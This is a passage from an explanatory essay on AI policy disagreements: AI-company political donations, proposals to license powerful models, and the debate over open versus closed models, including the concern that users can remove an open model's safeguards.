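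**Ties to AI companies** are the most sensitive subject. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) lists Anthropic alongside OpenAI and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz in a small group that has given over $180 million to political organisations. On this view, a company that profits from AI should not help choose its regulators, even if it asks for stricter rules. It need not give its grantees orders, because they can guess which demands would lose them the next donation. AI safety's best reply is the practical one that refusing Anthropic's money might have left candidates like Bores with much less support. Leading the Future had tens of millions of dollars to spend against them, and charities could not legally counter that spending.

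**Licensing** divides people over when the government should act. Supporters want a regulator to approve the most powerful models before release, because a fine would come too late if someone had already used a model to make a weapon. But licensing would favour the companies that can afford it, as Deborah Raji feared, and it would miss many present harms. For example, the software that led police to Angela Lipps is nothing like an advanced general model and would probably never need a licence.

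Open models, which anyone can download and modify, raise a similar problem. Many in AI safety worry that users can strip out a model's safeguards and that its developer can't recall it. Mozilla and others on the ethics side reply that outside researchers need access to find bias and other faults, and that closed models leave a few companies in control. Each camp has members who take the other view. A rule that applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities could satisfy some people in both camps, but they would first have to agree on how much proof to require and who should do the testing.
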